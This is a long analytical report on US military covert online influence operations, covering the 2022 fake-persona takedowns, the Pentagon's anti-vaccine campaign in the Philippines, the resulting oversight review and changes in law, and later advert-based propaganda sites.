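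The dates also don't quite match. Fang reports that Twitter suspended many of the accounts on CENTCOM's list on 16 May 2022, but Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory date the removals they studied to July and August. Twitter may have disclosed the May suspensions later, or there may have been two rounds of removals. Fang also wrongly describes the researchers' report as covering "thousands" of accounts, so the article is more reliable on Twitter's emails than on the 2022 dataset.

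### The trail to Tampa

The most direct technical evidence comes from Reuters' June 2024 article *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic*. Reuters reviewed an internal X document showing that X had used IP addresses and browser data to identify more than 150 fake accounts. The document said CENTCOM and its contractors operated the accounts from Tampa, a far more specific attribution than Meta's reference to "individuals".

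X's list was about the same size as Twitter's 2022 dataset, but it must include either accounts that the researchers considered overt or accounts they never received. Only about half of the accounts first shared with the researchers were covert, so the full dataset would contain fewer than 100 covert accounts even if all the late additions were covert. Reuters did not publish X's list, so outsiders cannot compare it with the dataset.

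There is some evidence that the accounts overlapped with those in the military's anti-vaccine operation. Relaying a senior defence official's account, Reuters wrote that the Stanford researchers' report had flagged "some of the same accounts". The official also acknowledged that the military had secretly disparaged China's vaccine. This is the closest thing to an official admission, but the official was anonymous and "some" could mean a handful or nearly all. Meta also said that the network it took down had posted about Covid-19 and that the company had removed some of those posts as misinformation.

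Reuters' sources gave further details of the earlier warnings. In the summer of 2020, Facebook executives told the Pentagon that their staff had easily identified its fake accounts. Two people familiar with the exchange said the military replied that it was using many of them for counterterrorism and asked Facebook to leave them up. The military is unlikely to have made that request about accounts it didn't run. Some of the accounts stayed active, and in early 2021 Facebook complained to President Joe Biden's new National Security Council.

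Both companies had therefore been discussing military accounts with the Pentagon for about two years by August 2022, when they publicly named only countries of origin. Their silence about the military does not show that they had no suspect. In 2026 DiResta described the operations as "linked to the Pentagon", a connection the original report had not made, but she added that the researchers had been unable to determine which contractors ran which accounts.

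### What the military explanation leaves open

Nobody has publicly explained the British connection. Twitter named Great Britain as a presumptive origin, and Meta found that the operators paid for Facebook advertising in both US dollars and British pounds. A British contractor, American staff working in Britain, or a joint operation with the British government would each explain both facts. No published evidence favours any of these explanations, and neither company has accused a British organisation.

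Facebook also listed the administrators of four Central Asian pages as being in France, although Meta said the network originated in the United States. The French location may have been part of the disguise, since the personas who supposedly ran the sham outlets often posted pictures of Paris, and at least one account on Odnoklassniki gave the city as its location. Operators in Florida could have appeared to be in France by routing their connections through a French server, but Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory did not establish whether they had.

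The four Twitter accounts with Iranian hardliner views are the hardest to explain as part of a US military campaign. The operators might have used them to attract government supporters or to observe hardline circles, or Twitter might have included another group's accounts by mistake. Most of the hardliner tweets came from one self-described "political science expert" with 3,769 followers. The persona's Facebook and Instagram accounts were suspended, but Meta did not include them in the data it gave the researchers.

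## What did the Pentagon's review change?

According to unnamed sources, the review restored a role for US diplomats in military influence operations and restricted messages aimed at whole populations. The Pentagon has never published its findings. In December 2022, Congress separately passed a law requiring the Pentagon to inform ambassadors, and that law was still in force in May 2026.

### The rules before 2022

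Commanders once needed approval from the US embassy in a country to run a psychological operation there in peacetime, three former Pentagon officials told Reuters. In 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper signed a secret order that gave competition with China and Russia the same priority as active combat. Commanders could then bypass the State Department when running operations against either country.

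Accounts differ on when Esper made the change. Woodruff Swan and Seligman (2021), in *Pentagon weighs keeping Trump-era change to ‘psychological operations’*, place it in the last months of Donald Trump's first term. They also describe a milder change that gave diplomats less time to comment. Their sources may have meant a later step that put the 2019 order into practice.

The order can't explain the whole network. The Afghan and Middle East campaigns began before 2019, and the Iranian campaign mostly attacked Iran's government, which was not covered by the order as Reuters describes it. The order best fits the Central Asian campaign, since those accounts dated from June 2020 onwards and criticised Russia and China.

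In 2019 Congress also affirmed that the defence secretary may conduct clandestine operations "in the information environment", even outside areas of active hostilities. The provision, section 1631 of that year's defence act, is reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Title 10*. It says it does not expand the secretary's powers, but it settled a legal doubt that had held commanders back. "Combatant commanders got really excited," a defence official told the Washington Post's Nakashima in *Pentagon opens sweeping review of clandestine psychological operations*. The official said contractors were just as eager for the classified work, and that military leaders had no training in overseeing it.

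The doubt arose from the legal meaning of "covert action". In military usage, a clandestine operation hides the activity, while a covert one hides the sponsor. A fake persona posts in public and hides only its sponsor, so it is covert by that definition. The National Security Act instead defines covert action as an attempt to influence conditions abroad while keeping the US government's role hidden, and requires the president to approve it in writing and report it to the intelligence committees in Congress. But the act exempts traditional military activities, which under section 1631 include clandestine military operations in the information environment.

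The same fake account could therefore need the president's approval if the CIA ran it, but only the defence secretary's if the military ran it. In return, the Pentagon has to brief the defence committees on its clandestine information operations every quarter. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, saw this as the same approach Congress had taken to military cyber operations.

Congress may not have learned much from the briefings. In May 2021 a senior member of Congress who oversaw the Pentagon told Woodruff Swan and Seligman that he knew of no operations under the faster procedure. By then the military had been disparaging China's Covid-19 aid for about a year.

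### What Kahl ordered

Colin Kahl, the undersecretary of defense for policy, disclosed his review in September 2022 at a meeting convened by the White House National Security Council. He gave the commands that ran psychological operations online until October to report what they had done, whom they had targeted, which tools they had used, why they had chosen those tactics and whether the tactics had worked. One official summed up his message as "You have to justify to me why you're doing these types of things".

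Facebook had complained about the accounts, and so had parts of the government outside the Pentagon. The White House worried that the Pentagon's policies were too broad and that the tactics could damage American credibility even if the messages were true. State Department officers had told the military not to promote US policy through fake personas, because they did not want to be caught faking grassroots support. The CIA was also unhappy, perhaps partly because it considered covert influence its own responsibility.

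Existing Pentagon doctrine discouraged falsehoods, but no specific rule required psychological operations to be truthful. A defence official told Nakashima that the tweet about Afghan refugees' missing organs would "absolutely be a violation of doctrine and training practices" if CENTCOM had posted it. But AFP quoted Ryder, the Pentagon's spokesman, as saying that operations against adversaries could sometimes involve "not truthful information".

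### Did *Unheard Voice* cause the review?

A senior defence official told Reuters that an internal review began in late 2021, after Facebook complained to the Biden White House, and intensified once the Stanford researchers had published their findings.

Nakashima describes what is probably the same earlier review, although she gives no start date. A draft called for tighter policies, training and oversight, and for closer coordination with the State Department and the CIA. According to the draft, poor training and poor supervision of contractors had led to cases of false information, but the problem was not systemic. Two officials said that Pentagon leaders did little with the draft until *Unheard Voice* came out and journalists started asking questions.

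The Pentagon already knew about the problem, but the researchers' report made it harder to ignore. Without the report, Kahl might never have demanded a full accounting from the commands.

### The anti-vaccine campaign

The senior official said that the 2021 review had uncovered the military's campaign against Chinese vaccines. This somewhat overstates the review's role, because the National Security Council had already ordered the military to stop all anti-vaccine messaging that spring.

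The campaign began in the spring of 2020. China was gaining influence by offering masks and vaccines, and its officials were suggesting, without evidence, that an American had brought the virus to Wuhan. Military personnel and contractors in Tampa used fake accounts to tell Filipinos that Chinese masks, test kits and vaccines could not be trusted. Reuters found at least 300 accounts on X that matched former officials' descriptions of the operation. CENTCOM ran its own version for Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East, which exploited fears that the vaccines contained pork gelatin.

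At least six senior State Department officials responsible for Southeast Asia had objected to the campaign. Before Esper's order, their opposition might have stopped it. Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts or whether anyone refused a vaccine because of them.

The Pentagon defended its decision when Reuters published its investigation in June 2024, according to *Pentagon Stands by Secret Anti-Vaccination Disinformation Campaign in Philippines After Reuters Report* (2024). Its private reply to the Philippine government was more contrite. In a document dated 25 June and quoted by the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, the department admitted that it had questioned "the safety and efficacy of Sinovac", the main Chinese vaccine there. The Star's *US admits to Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024) reports that the Pentagon conceded "some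 missteps" and said it had "vastly improved oversight and accountability of information operations" since 2022. This statement supports the claim that the rules changed, but gives no details of the changes.

### What the review reportedly found and changed

Most of what is known about the review's results comes from two unnamed sources in the Reuters investigation. One, a person with direct knowledge of the review, said it found that General Dynamics IT, the main contractor for the anti-vaccine campaign, had not done enough to hide where the fake accounts came from, and that military leaders had too little control over their contractors.

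The criticism of General Dynamics IT is that it hid fake accounts poorly, not that it used them. If the military learned only from that criticism, it would keep using fake accounts and hide them better.

The senior defence official said the Pentagon had gone further, rescinding the parts of Esper's order that let commanders bypass ambassadors and requiring commanders to work closely with US diplomats in the countries they wanted to influence. The official said the new policy also restricted "broad population messaging" of the kind used to promote vaccine hesitancy. Reuters did not publish the policy's wording, so it is unclear how strict that limit is or whether it amounts to a ban.

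The official also said the review had found other social and political messaging "many, many leagues away" from any acceptable military objective, but would not elaborate. That sounds worse than the isolated failures in Nakashima's account of the earlier draft. The reviewers may have found more problems after that draft, or the two reporters' sources may have judged the same material differently.

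### What is on the public record

The defence act signed on 23 December 2022 added two sections to federal law. The first bars the defence secretary from authorising an information operation intended to affect a country without fully informing the "chief of mission" there, usually the ambassador. The second requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours of putting a new psychological operations plan into effect. The notice must describe the target audience, methods and cost. Neither section mentions Kahl's review, so it is unclear whether the review influenced them.

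| Rule | Role of US diplomats | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Before Esper's order | Embassy approval needed in peacetime | Former officials, in Reuters |
| Esper's order | Commanders could bypass diplomats in operations against China and Russia | Former officials, in Reuters |
| After the review | Commanders must work closely with diplomats | Unnamed senior official, in Reuters |
| Law of December 2022 | Defence secretary must fully inform the ambassador | U.S. Code |

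The law is weaker than the old approval rule because an ambassador who objects has no veto. It also has no provision for countries without a US ambassador, such as Iran, which one of the four covert campaigns targeted.

Two closed meetings of the Defense Policy Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, show that the subject had reached senior levels. In December 2022 the board discussed how the department planned and conducted information operations, according to the Department of Defense's *Closed Meeting Report of the Defense Policy Board*. General Jonathan Braga, the commander who, according to Reuters, had pressed for the campaign in Southeast Asia, was one of the briefers. In March 2023 the board considered how well the military's work fitted with the rest of the government's messaging, and heard from the State Department, the CIA and the National Security Council staff. The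 department published the topics and the attendees' names, but no conclusions.

The most detailed official document is the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Management Advisory* (2022), which the Pentagon released in redacted form in 2024. It came from a separate evaluation of the military's web operations centre, the hub for online psychological operations under Special Operations Command. The inspector general began that evaluation in May 2022, three months before *Unheard Voice*. A council of senior officers had approved 17 actions in August 2020 to bring the centre up to full strength, and the *Management Advisory* found nine of them incomplete.

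One unfinished action was a handbook for online psychological operations, which the centre said it had too few staff to write. An office that shared responsibility for the handbook had done nothing and asked the inspectors for a copy of the instructions. The office of the assistant secretary for special operations, which oversees influence policy, was unsure why it was on the list. The military's general doctrine on psychological operations dated from 2014.

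These failings make the reports of weak supervision more believable. But the inspector general wanted the centre to finish expanding, and the advisory did not cover whether fake personas were a good idea.

### The argument over fake personas

DiResta and Perrino argued in October 2022 that the military should stop using fake accounts and fake engagement altogether. They wrote that the military had gained little from the fake personas and, by using them, had given up a tradition of selective but truthful American messaging. They also thought copying Russia's methods helped Russia, because one of its aims is to make people doubt that objective truth exists. They proposed publicly exposing hostile networks and competing through openly truthful messages.

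Defence officials replied that America's rivals would not stop. "Ceding an entire domain to an adversary would be unwise," one told Nakashima. Some also thought that an account appearing to belong to an Afghan woman or Iranian student could persuade people who would distrust the US government. A March 2022 CENTCOM briefing, cited by the Department of Defense Inspector General, put US spending on global influence at about $880 million a year and China's at about $10 billion. Those figures came from public sources and left out covert spending.

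The spending gap may justify doing more, but it doesn't justify using fake personas, because the military can compete without them. Most of its influence operations already run under its own name. The officials' case is stronger for narrow uses, such as infiltrating a closed terrorist chat group, which DiResta and Perrino left as an open question.

Some supporters of the military's online influence work also wanted limits on it. The official who warned against ceding the domain called for "stronger policy guardrails". Michael Lumpkin, whose 2014 memo had kept the regional commands' online work going, now said clandestine influence should have a narrow role under "intrusive oversight". The reported limit on broad population messaging is fairly close to his position.

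Since then, many practitioners have worried more about America falling behind. In 2025 General Bryan Fenton, then head of Special Operations Command, told lawmakers that the national security apparatus deserved an "F" for information operations, according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth issues directive to bring back ‘psyop’ terminology*. Wasickanin (2026) likewise wrote in *The U.S. Army's Bold New Approach to Psychological Operations and Cognitive Warfare* that adversaries were outmanoeuvring the United States. Some practitioners blame slow approvals and want whole campaigns approved in advance so that commanders can respond within days.

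Speed matters when a false story is spreading, and advance approval could work for routine messages. But the anti-vaccine campaign weighs against weakening the diplomats' role again. The diplomats saw the danger before it started, and commanders went ahead over their objections.

### Practice since 2023

General Dynamics IT kept its business with the military after the review, winning a $493 million contract in February 2024 to continue providing clandestine influence services, according to Reuters. The Pentagon may have decided that tighter supervision would fix the problems, or it may have had few other contractors able to do the work.

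Special Operations Command also wanted more automation. Its wish list, reviewed by The Intercept (2025), included machine-learning software to "influence foreign target audiences" and "suppress dissenting arguments". The command hoped to buy the technology on the list within five to seven years.

On 2 December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replaced the term "military information support operations" with the older "psychological operations" (PSYOP). The Department of War's *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* (2025), issued under the Pentagon's new name, says the two terms mean the same thing. It does not mention approvals, but it orders a revision of the department's 2016 instruction on these operations by the end of September 2026.

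The U.S. Code's law on informing ambassadors, *Notifications relating to military operations in the information environment*, was still in force with its 2022 wording on 2 May 2026. No public document shows whether the Pentagon's own stricter policy also remains in force, and a defence secretary could change that policy without asking Congress.

Diplomats may be becoming partners in this work as well as a check on it. Orr Bueno (2026) reports that a State Department directive told embassies to counter anti-American propaganda by recruiting local influencers and coordinating, "as appropriate", with military information units. Ioanes (2026) reports in *US Army's 8th Psychological Operations Group inactivated* that the Army inactivated the group in October 2026 as part of a wider reorganisation of its PSYOP forces.

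### From fake personas to adverts

In May 2026 DiResta described a network of seven news sites that had similar code and published in languages including Arabic, Persian, Russian, Spanish and Korean. Google's public advertising records showed that General Dynamics IT bought adverts for all seven and for a site that CENTCOM openly sponsored. Four of the seven also shared a Google tracking code with Al-Mashareq, one of the CENTCOM sites that a fake persona had promoted before 2022. DiResta cautioned that these links did not prove who commissioned or controlled the new sites.

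The sites' audience seems to have come from paid promotion. Entorno Diario, aimed at Latin America, received more than 56 million views on X from 227 posts. Its English-language account posted similar material but got only 2,426 views from 135 posts, which suggests somebody paid to promote the Spanish version. DiResta found no sign of fake personas or bot farms promoting the network.

The content was also more accurate than the missing-organs story. DiResta checked 42 of Entorno Diario's promoted articles and found only one major factual error, where an article confused two criminal groups. The slant came from which stories the site chose and how it framed them. About 70 per cent of the articles she recovered from the site mentioned China, and none seemed to portray its role in the region favourably.

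Disclosure got worse, however. The Intercept reported in April 2026 that the two newer sites, Al-Fassel and Pishtaz News, disclosed only that the US government funded them. The older sites had named CENTCOM, but those that stayed online after *Unheard Voice* switched to the vaguer wording. The newer sites' Instagram accounts did not disclose any government funding.

The use of AI-generated faces appears to have continued. In January 2026 Al-Fassel posted a news summary on YouTube, read by a man in a blue blazer who almost never blinked. Two experts told The Intercept that he was probably AI-generated. The faces in the 2022 case had belonged to supposed members of the public, whereas this one belonged to a newsreader for an outlet that disclosed its US funding, though only in small print.

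The Intercept's *The Pentagon Is Running an AI Propaganda Mill Targeting Latin America* (2026) describes a cruder example, a site called La Tilde that mixed personal finance tips with praise for US military operations. A detection tool flagged several articles as partly or wholly machine-written, though such tools can be wrong. A defence official said the site belonged to Special Operations Command South. The command's spokesman confirmed only that it was a government operation.

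DiResta suggested that the move to adverts might reflect the Pentagon's review, but she did not claim to have shown it. The fake accounts had attracted little engagement and the platforms kept catching them, so contractors had good reason to try advertising even without the review. Her search also started from known websites, so it would have missed fake personas that never linked to them. General Dynamics IT's 2024 contract was for clandestine work, which the company would not normally advertise under its own name.
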